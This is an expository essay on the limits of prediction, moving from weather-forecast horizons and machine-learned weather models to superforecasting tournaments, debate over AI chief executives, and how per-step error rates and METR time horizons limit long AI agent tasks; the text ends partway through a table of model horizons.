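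The gains have continued. ECMWF (2025) reported clear improvements after it upgraded its physical model in November 2024. It has also increased its lead over other global centres in upper-air forecasts several days ahead, according to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. But it found that some other centres had overtaken it in forecasts of conditions near the ground, especially at shorter ranges.

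Observations and methods improved at the same time as computing, so computing accounts for only part of the extra days. Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to separate the three contributions, since each depends on the others. A more accurate model agrees better with the measurements, so forecasters can use more of them, which improves the next forecast.

Comparing the two hemispheres helps a little to separate the causes of better forecasts. In the 1980s, forecasts were clearly worse for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. After 1999 the gap almost closed. Faster hardware can't explain this by itself, because the same model on the same computer produced the forecasts for both hemispheres.

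Bauer and colleagues attribute the change to better use of satellite data through *four-dimensional variational data assimilation*, a method ECMWF introduced in 1997. It searches for the starting state from which the model best reproduces all the measurements over a period such as 12 hours, allowing for the likely error in each. Forecasters already had satellite data, but this method let them extract much more information from it. The search runs the model over the same 12 hours about 100 times, so faster computers contributed by making this better method practical.

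Gaps in the measurements still cause forecast errors far away. Bauer and colleagues describe a February 2014 forecast that was badly wrong over Europe by the sixth day. When researchers repeated the forecast but kept the model close to the observed weather in one part of the tropical East Pacific, where wind measurements are sparse, the error over Europe fell by about half.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

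A 2024 review, *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, small errors doubled about every five days, and the panel extrapolated from this rate to a limit of about two weeks. Another model of the time lost all predictability only after 19 to 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error.

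If forecast errors double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks, and measurements ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by more than 16 days. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, and the panel's figure depended on the quality of the measurements it assumed.

Lorenz's 1969 argument about whirls of many sizes implies a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In the standard theory of turbulence, errors in whirls half as large take about 63 per cent as long to grow. If measuring all whirls of air down to a certain size allows a five-day forecast, also measuring those half as large adds 3.1 days. Each further halving adds less, first 2.0 days and then 1.2, so even the finest measurements can't extend the forecast beyond about 13.5 days.

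Lorenz suggested a range of "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he could not rigorously defend some of his assumptions. The 2024 review notes that his model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. It compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Both are reasonable extrapolations from limited evidence rather than laws of physics, so useful forecasts beyond two weeks are not ruled out in principle.

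Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a much more detailed model. They ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model for 20 days from six dates, with ten slightly different starting states for each date. They used realistic starting errors first, then errors ten times smaller. The smaller errors extended useful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days, but helped much less with small features such as thunderstorms.

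In December 2015, a forecast run that began from almost the same state as the main forecast predicted that fifteen days later northern Europe would be slightly mild and most of the United States would be extremely cold. Northern Europe turned out unusually cold, which the main forecast also missed, and most of the United States was close to normal.

*Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) varied the starting errors in ICON over a thousandfold range. As the errors fell to about a tenth of today's level, the horizon grew steadily, as the horizon formula predicts. Further reductions added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error a user will tolerate and on whether ICON, whose finest grid here was 20 kilometres, represents the growth of errors correctly.

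By this account, today's forecasts still get the full benefit of better measurements, and the fixed limit would matter only after roughly a tenfold improvement.

### Models that learn from past weather

Since about 2022, researchers have built forecast models that contain no equations of motion, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They train a neural network to take the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and predict its state 6 or 24 hours later. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input. Most of the training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old measurements with a physical model.

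Machine-learned weather models need very little computing to run. Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model, at a similar grid spacing. A set of forecasts took 16 core-hours with Pangu-Weather and 2,900 with ICON, about 180 times as much. Their errors for upper-level winds three days ahead were about the same, with Pangu-Weather's marginally smaller. The core-hour figures don't include training.

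Forecasting centres now use learned models daily. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the operational launch of its own model, the AIFS, among the year's main developments, and *AICON* (2026) describes another global model in operation. ECMWF also runs learned and physical ensembles side by side, and its *Newsletter #187* compares their temperature forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026.

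The best learned models beat the best physical ones on many common measures, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). The learned models are weaker on fine detail and on extreme events unlike any in their training data. This matters for planning because a city may need a forecast most before record-breaking weather.

### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

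Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from a better starting state in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran it from the usual starting state, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how a slight change to each starting value would have altered the error. They then adjusted the values to reduce the error and repeated the process hundreds of times, over longer and longer periods.

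They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, the useful range reached 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

The adjustments used the weather of the following weeks, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Likewise, someone who has watched the object in Guinn's map for 60 steps can work out its starting position far more exactly than any instrument could have measured it, but too late to predict step 60. Vonich and Hakim say that forecasters don't yet have a way to identify such starting states in real time.

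There is evidence that the adjusted states do more than give the model the answer. A starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so it can't simply store that weather. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other studies suggest ERA5 makes too weak.

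However, much of the gain disappeared when Pangu-Weather ran from the same starting states. Its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the gap. The adjustments had probably also compensated for GraphCast's own faults, and those corrections would not help another model.

### What the missing butterfly effect means

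In their earlier experiment, Selz and Craig ran forecasts with realistic starting errors and others with errors a thousand times smaller. In ICON, the tiny errors at first grew extremely fast, especially in areas of storms and rain, and then spread to larger weather systems. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at the same slow rate as large errors. After three days, the differences between its forecasts, measured by wind energy, were about 100,000 times too small.

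Pangu-Weather therefore lacks the process that limits forecasts in Lorenz's argument. In the model, unlike in the real atmosphere, better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. Vonich and Hakim found the same slow growth of tiny errors in GraphCast, which weakens their evidence against the two-week limit. Without fast-growing errors, a delicate adjustment to a model's starting state can keep its effect for weeks, but in the real atmosphere thunderstorms might overwhelm that effect within days.

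Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion. Their adjusted forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which includes thunderstorms, so perhaps errors in small features have only a weak effect on large weather systems. In that case, it would be correct for the learned models to omit the fast error growth. But a search with hindsight could also find adjustments that happen to imitate the later effects of storms. Researchers could settle the question by finding such starting states using only the measurements available on the day, then checking whether the forecasts are still accurate after two weeks.

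Selz and Craig side with the physical models. In their 2026 tests, none of six learned models reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In several, errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from rounding and other numerical noise. In two of them it disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Selz and Craig think the training data is the cause. The errors in ERA5 are about a thousand times larger than the ones in their experiment, so it has no examples a network could learn from to predict how such small errors grow.

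### Accuracy from leaving things out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that learned weather models are accurate for the same reason that they lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without the rapid errors they cause.

One study compared two networks on a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than the one trained on everything, and its forecast errors grew about eight times more slowly. The network trained on complete data behaved more like the system itself, including its butterfly effect, which made its forecasts worse.

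Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days, but the 1-hour network comes closest to reproducing the butterfly effect. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times for each day of forecast, giving it more chances to add its own errors.

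*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) tests four newer models that predict a range of outcomes and concludes that future models need stronger physical constraints to be reliable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues answer that making models more physically realistic may reduce accuracy in everyday forecasts, though the missing physics could matter for rare extremes and for climate projections. For forecasts of large-scale weather a few days ahead, leaving out detail works as a good abstraction does in planning.

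### Speed, method and data

The learned models provide something close to an experiment on the value of computing power. At the rate Bauer and colleagues describe, hardware takes about 11 years to become 180 times more powerful. Pangu-Weather reduced the computing needed for a forecast by that factor at once, yet its useful range of 9.3 days is about the same as that of the physical models. A centre can use the freed computing power to run thousands of extra forecasts, which give better probabilities. Averaging an ensemble also cancels some of the random errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study in which this extended skill to about 23 days. But thousands of forecasts from the same imperfect measurements do little to show what the weather will be in one place on day 15.

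At that range, an accurate starting state matters more than computing speed. Zhang and colleagues found that making the starting errors ten times smaller extended forecasts by up to five days. Forecasters had taken about 50 years to gain that much, at a day per decade. Such an improvement would need better instruments, especially for winds over the tropics, and better ways of combining their measurements. In 2015 each global forecast used only 5 to 10 per cent of the available satellite data, though that fraction contained most of the useful information.

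Method has made a large difference too. An older approach searched the archive for a day that resembled today and used what followed as the forecast. By one estimate, this would take about 10^30 years of records to work well. The learned models need about 40 years, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another.

However, those 40 years of data also depend on physical modelling, because ECMWF made ERA5 by using a physical model to fill the gaps between measurements and keep the measurements consistent with one another. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast also start each new forecast from a state that a physical model helped to estimate. The small amount of computation needed to run them therefore excludes much of the computation behind their accuracy, just as the computation for one chess move excludes the training of the network that chose it. The comparison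 shows that a learned method can reuse decades of physical modelling with very little computation, but it doesn't show that the method could have worked without that modelling.

Training on this record also limits what the networks can learn. Selz and Craig suggest that a network could in principle learn the butterfly effect from a very long, detailed run of a physical model, though they doubt this is practical. The network would then imitate that model, including any mistakes in how it handles storms. More exact records of the real atmosphere would avoid this problem, but nobody can now take better measurements of the past 40 years.

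## Forecasting politics and business

Forecasters of politics and business have to judge how other people will behave, because there are no known equations of motion for an election or a market. These forecasters often never find out how accurate their judgements were. A company board's ten-year strategy depends on such forecasts.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence brings only a small advantage in long-term strategy. They reasoned roughly as follows:

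1. In any complex situation, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach.
2. Beyond some distance, even the best forecast is no more accurate than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Anyone can apply the rule of thumb, so extra skill brings no advantage beyond that distance.
4. The strategies of companies and countries depend on events that far away.
5. A machine that reasons much better than people will therefore gain less over them as a chief executive than as an engineer.

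The weather fits the first three steps, since even the best models do no better than the seasonal average a few weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts behave similarly. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both the questions that a rule of thumb can almost answer and those where nothing beats a random guess, and to work on the ones in between.

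The fourth step is less certain, because a ten-year strategy also depends on prices in the first two years. A firm that predicts those prices better than its rivals may reach year ten with more money and customers.

Barak and Edelman call a task short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. A bridge may stand for a century, but designing it is a short-term task, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A plan to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. One reader of their essay objected that real jobs don't fit neatly into these two categories. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and many companies concentrate on the next quarter.

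Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment compares a firm run by a human chief executive, with AI engineers and advisers, to a firm run entirely by AI systems. An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explain how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. People then decide whether to follow the advice. An AI chief executive would pursue a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm follows it to the end. They compare this to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. They expect such strategies to fail because the world is too unpredictable, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

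An AI chief executive might not need to search the enormous tree of possible decisions if it had superhuman intuition about which ones would work out. Barak and Edelman can't rule this out, but they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning. Chess networks that play at master strength without any search are some evidence that a machine can learn such intuition. However, those networks learned from millions of games, and there is no comparable record of companies facing the same conditions over and over.

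Barak and Edelman make a related point about training by trial and error. If the board makes 40 quarterly decisions, each with a 10 per cent chance of bankrupting the firm, only about 1.5 per cent of attempts survive all ten years, so a system that learns only from the final result would rarely get useful feedback. A firm also can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can. This is a stronger objection to an AI chief executive than the limits of prediction, because it applies even if the next ten years are predictable in principle.

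### What Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data on Swedish men in prominent occupations. Dal Bó and colleagues compiled the men's scores on the army's entrance tests and their later earnings.

| Occupation | Test score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
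| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Of the occupations in the table, executives and politicians make the longest-range decisions, yet they score lower than doctors and economists. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

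That doesn't follow if leadership also requires other qualities. Suppose that ten unrelated qualities matter equally for running a company, and that companies hire only people in the top 0.1 per cent for the ten combined. Those people will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, so they would look unexceptional on a test of any one, even though it matters as much as the others. The large-company executives in the table score 0.85, which is not far below this.

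Differences in how the occupations select people could also explain the gap. Medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which resemble the army's test more than a board's reasons for choosing a chief executive do. Barak and Edelman also used their own judgment to decide which jobs involve long-range decisions, and the table doesn't measure how far ahead anyone plans.

Among the executives, scores rise with company size, and those at the largest firms earn nearly three times as much as those at the smallest. The companies with the most at stake have the highest-scoring leaders, which suggests that test scores matter to strategy. But high scores may simply help people win promotion. Barak and Edelman accept that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but find it implausible that firms would pay so much and still choose badly.

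The data also cover only a narrow range of human ability. The average gap between the doctors and the executives of the smallest firms is less than one standard deviation, and a machine might differ from all these men by far more than they differ from one another. When readers raised this point, Barak replied that nobody can rule out that the pattern changes at much higher levels of ability, but that there is no evidence that it does. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a much more capable machine would perform as an executive.

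### Objections to the shrinking advantage

Other readers disputed the reasoning itself. One agreed that the best possible forecast gets less accurate with distance, but denied that it gets easier to make. If the best ten-year forecast of a market is only slightly more accurate than the average, finding that improvement may take more skill than forecasting next month accurately. On this view, extra skill helps most at medium range, as Barak and Edelman say, but its benefit shrinks gradually after that and need not reach zero at the point where people stop beating the rule of thumb.

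Another objection is that wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, and an actor that invests well can keep building on its gains. The weather, by contrast, varies within a fixed range, so a forecaster who knows nothing about today can use the seasonal average. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the long-term growth trend well, and that the rest is noise, which misleads complicated models more than simple ones.

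His reply works for someone who only wants to predict the trend. But the board wants to know how building a second factory would change the trend, and it can't learn that from the rule "sales grow 3 per cent a year". A planner can also start with slow processes, such as population ageing, and use them to guide decisions about faster ones.

Some readers thought an AI could succeed without any advantage in long-range prediction, by making simple plans and carrying them out with superior engineering or persuasion. Barak and Edelman anticipated part of this objection. They compare an AI that plans for the long term with people who also have powerful AI tools, so they expect both sides to have excellent engineers. People would still have to specify each task for their tools and check the results, which could slow them down, but customers and partners may trust a firm more when people run it.

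### Four years of scored forecasts

Forecasting tournaments test the value of skill more directly than job titles do. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university groups to predict hundreds of political and economic events using any methods they liked. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the project had no statistical models for most of the questions.

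A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers gave a probability and could change it as often as they wished until the question closed. The organisers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better. The tournament added up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance, and so a 10 per cent chance of not happening, scores

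(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. A forecaster who is always 85 per cent confident, and right 85 per cent of the time, averages about 0.25.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years. They assigned most volunteers at random to work alone or in a team, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year they took the 60 best performers, about the top 2 per cent, and put them in five teams of 12. These were the *superforecasters*. The average Brier scores for the second year cover only questions that stayed open for at least a month:

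| Group | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Everyone's forecasts improved as news arrived and the deadline approached. But superforecasters were as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last week. Better judgement therefore improved accuracy about as much as all the news that appeared while the question was open.

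*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. About 70 per cent kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They were not just lucky, since lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average the following year.

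Talent explains some of forecasters' accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. But training also helps. *Developing expert political judgment* found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years.

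Trained forecasters noted which techniques they used for each prediction. They did best when they used comparison classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened before. To judge whether a prime minister will lose office within three months, for example, a forecaster might start with how often prime ministers in similar trouble have lost office that quickly. Forecasts made with this technique had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique (lower is better). Part of the gap may be because people use comparison classes on questions where a good comparison is easy to find.

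Using information well seems to have mattered more than having better information. AI Impacts reports that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 to 30 per cent, although the analysts could read classified material. The project combined many people's forecasts and gave more weight to the best forecasters, so the comparison is between a whole method and a market, not between individuals.

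### 300 days against 100

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in their book *Superforecasting* that superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters predicting events 100 days ahead. Tetlock later described another analysis in which superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead, but AI Impacts found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

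The scores by week fit this pattern, but they don't confirm the exact ratio. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418. Only questions that stayed open unusually long could have forecasts from 300 days ahead, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. If many of them asked about dramatic events that rarely happen within a year, a cautious forecaster could score well by always giving a low probability.

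In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala took this result to mean that superforecasters could predict three times as far ahead as other people. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, and they had many questions to answer, so he thought they probably did not consider vastly more factors than anyone else. He argued that if modest improvements in judgement can triple how far ahead people can predict, an AI may not need exponentially more computation to predict much further ahead than people do.

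Sotala suggested how forecasting might improve further. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Klein described a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. People with less expertise named only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on their political leanings. The professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he overestimated how ruthlessly the government would close unproductive plants. He could have added the government's caution to his model for future predictions.

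Superforecasters consider more than three causes, but they still combine them by feel. One listed Saudi Arabia's large financial reserves, its need to pay for social spending, and its lack of control over American drilling, then judged the chance of a cut in oil production with the words "Feels no-ish, 80%". Sotala expects that an AI with a larger working memory could calculate how such causes affect one another. It could also investigate several of them at once and share the findings as a team does, but without the delays of reading and writing.

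The tournament is good evidence against the idea that any gain in foresight requires exponentially better data. Suppose errors in political forecasts grew as they do in a chaotic system, and an ordinary forecaster's error grew a hundredfold in 100 days before the forecast became useless. Over 300 days it would grow a millionfold. To forecast as well at 300 days as an ordinary forecaster does at 100 through better measurement alone, a superforecaster would need to start with an error 10,000 times smaller. Superforecasters had much the same public information as everyone else, so they can't have had such an advantage. Either political events don't behave this way over a few months, or ordinary forecasters used what they knew poorly.

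The 300-day result is weaker evidence about how far ahead anyone can predict, because it compares two groups of people without measuring either group's prediction horizon. Superforecasters might predict three times as far ahead as the other group within the first year and still do no better than the baseline by year five.

Sotala also overstated how quickly superforecasters improved. He gave their score as 0.25 at the end of the first year and 0.07 by the end of the second. But 0.07 is their score for forecasts made in the last week of a question, when the answer was often nearly clear. Their first-week forecasts in the same year scored 0.25.

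Extra thinking did contribute to their success. AI Impacts' ranking of factors associated with accuracy places the number of times people updated a forecast and the time they spent deliberating above intelligence. Both are human counterparts of test-time compute, so the tournament doesn't show that judgement improved without more computation. But it suggests that the necessary increase was moderate, since nobody in the tournament thought thousands of times longer than anyone else.

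Sotala's hope for much larger simulations goes beyond this evidence. A model with a thousand causes needs an estimate of how each one works, and many of those estimates will be wrong. The comparison-class technique did well with very few causes, and a large simulation would have to forecast better than that technique to show that its size helps.

### When experience teaches nothing

Klein and Daniel Kahneman disagreed for years about whether to trust experts' intuition. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it, which Sotala quotes. The field must have stable relationships between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next, which they called *validity*. The expert must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity. Kahneman and Klein thought that the prices of individual shares and long-term political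 events have almost none.

High validity can coexist with uncertainty. A good poker player often loses a hand but wins more money over a year, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. A board could likewise benefit from good judgement even if many of its forecasts turn out wrong.

Poor forecasts in a field may result from low validity or poor feedback. James Shanteau, who studied expertise in many professions, classed weather forecasters as good performers and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers as poor ones. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and learns the answer the next morning, while an analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn whether the analysis was right.

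The tournaments supplied some of the missing feedback by turning vague issues into questions with definite answers and scoring everyone's forecasts. Some people became clearly better than others, so political events a few months away were more predictable than analysts' poor record suggested.

An executive might see the results of three or four ten-year strategies in a career, and a faster AI would get no more results in the same period. It could learn from the histories of thousands of other companies, as weather-forecasting networks learned from decades of past weather. But those companies faced different markets, and their records often leave out the reasons for their decisions.

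Long-range forecasts have mostly done poorly. In an earlier study that lasted about 15 years, Tetlock found that political experts forecast the long term no better than people who just read newspapers. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. Tetlock later wrote that there is no evidence that anyone can predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious.

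The experts' failure shows that years of study and access to more facts don't extend foresight by themselves. Kahneman and Klein concluded from it that the task is impossible, but this is too strong because neither the experts nor the newspaper readers had much chance to learn from scored forecasts. The experts may have had the wrong kind of knowledge or used it badly, as many of the tournament's volunteers did at first.

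Some things change slowly enough to predict decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. How far ahead forecasters can show skill therefore depends on the political question. The same is true in business. Everyone who will turn 20 in 2046 has already been born, so a university can estimate its future supply of students far better than a fashion company can estimate next year's most popular colour.

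A forecaster who misses a surprise may still predict its consequences. Tetlock and Gardner had no evidence that superforecasters could foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001. They thought superforecasters could do well on the questions that followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

Tetlock has also proposed breaking a distant question into related questions that can be answered sooner. A board that wants to know whether a new technology will dominate its market in ten years could ask whether prices will fall by a fifth this year and whether two large customers will adopt it. The board would learn the answers in time to change its plan, and it would get regular practice at forecasting. Tetlock had not yet tested the idea when AI Impacts described it.

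### AI forecasters in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals won the early rounds, but the bots have improved since.

A tie between bots and professionals could mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict from public information, in which case the bots will stop improving. It could also mean that the bots are passing the human level and will keep improving, as chess programs did in the 1990s. Later contests could help to show which explanation is right, because a team of bots can pull well ahead only if the professionals were missing something that could be predicted.

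ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws its questions from datasets and forecasting markets, and each source counts for half of the overall score. Since March 2026 its main measure has been the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Perfect foresight scores 100 per cent, and answering 50–50 every time scores 50 per cent.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons and those from data sets. Some of the market questions, such as the price of a commodity on a given date, are similar to the data questions. A program can often answer these by extending a trend, which takes less political judgement than predicting whether a government will fall. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to stress what the test leaves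 out, but the shortage of long-range results is a real limitation.

A bot's score in contests like these depends on its model, its test-time compute and the news it finds, so the rankings don't show which of these has made bots better. To separate them, researchers could give one model the same articles and run it for one, ten and a hundred minutes on each question. They could then change only the model, or only the articles. If a hundred times more running time barely changed the score while a newer model raised it substantially, solution quality would be the main source of the gain.

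Researchers would also need to group the scores by how far ahead each question looked. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that any advantage the bots have over people will shrink towards zero on the most distant questions, while Sotala's suggests that better models will make useful forecasts further ahead. ForecastBench's early results can't show which is right, because they come mostly from the questions with the shortest horizons.

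There is therefore no evidence yet of how well today's AI forecasts years ahead, partly because nobody can score a five-year forecast by a 2026 model until 2031. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before, say, 2010 and ask it to forecast the following decade, but they would have to keep later information out of its training data. Simulated businesses give quicker results, though their designers have already decided how the customers behave.

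## How the error rate per step limits long tasks

A company with a good ten-year strategy still has to carry it out, and its staff must do thousands of small things correctly, such as ordering parts and entering figures. Most of these steps need no forecast, but one unnoticed mistake can sometimes ruin the whole project. The same is true of an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It can fail at a long task even with a correct plan for every step.

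### Fewer errors or more speed

Suppose that each step has a chance p of a fatal error, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of completing n steps without a fatal error falls to one half when n is about 0.69/p, where p is the error rate per step and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Half of attempts therefore survive about 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent, and about 693 steps at 0.1 per cent. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Running the agent ten times faster doesn't have this effect, because it still makes a fatal error after the same number of steps, in a tenth of the time.

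Reducing errors lengthens the tasks a model can complete much more than faster hardware deepens a full chess search, where a thousandfold speed-up adds only about two plies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can hide such gains. On a ten-step task, for example, lowering the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the success rate only from 90 to 99 per cent, but the model can now handle tasks ten times as long.

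### Checks and retries

Speed becomes useful once the agent can check its work. Suppose a quick, completely reliable check follows each step, and the agent can retry a failed step once. If the two tries fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. Half of all attempts at a task would then get through about 6,900 steps. Retries add only 1 per cent to the agent's work, not counting the checks.

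Without a check, the agent could do each step three times and take the majority answer. This triples the work and lowers the error rate per step to about 0.03 per cent, which is enough for about 2,300 steps.

Checking only at the end helps far less than checking each step. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a task of 693 steps succeeds about once in 1,060 attempts. With a check and one retry at every step, it succeeds 93 per cent of the time. If an agent must redo the whole task until it passes a final check, every 100 extra steps multiply the number of attempts needed by about 2.7. A machine a thousand times faster can then handle at most about 690 more steps in the same time, however long the task already was. Task length therefore grows only with the logarithm of computing speed, as depth does in a full chess search. Checking each step avoids this limit.

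Programmers often have good checks, because they can run their code and see whether it works. Lean, which verified Claude's proofs about 3SUM, is even stricter. But a retry helps only if it doesn't repeat the first mistake. Suppose that on one step in a thousand the agent lacks some necessary knowledge and fails however often it tries, while its other errors are random. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but one retry now lowers it only to about 0.11 per cent. The length rises to about 640 steps instead of 6,900, and further retries can't raise it above 693.

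A weak check does about as much damage. If it misses one error in ten, the error rate after a retry is again about 0.11 per cent. A check can also reject good work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones. If a review fixes half of the errors but spoils one correct step in 200, the error rate stays at about 1 per cent.

### How METR measures long tasks

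METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports the task time horizons of leading models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores most of the results. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

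A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a likely range of 107 to 161 days. The table gives METR's estimates for five models, then a later one for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee,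 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
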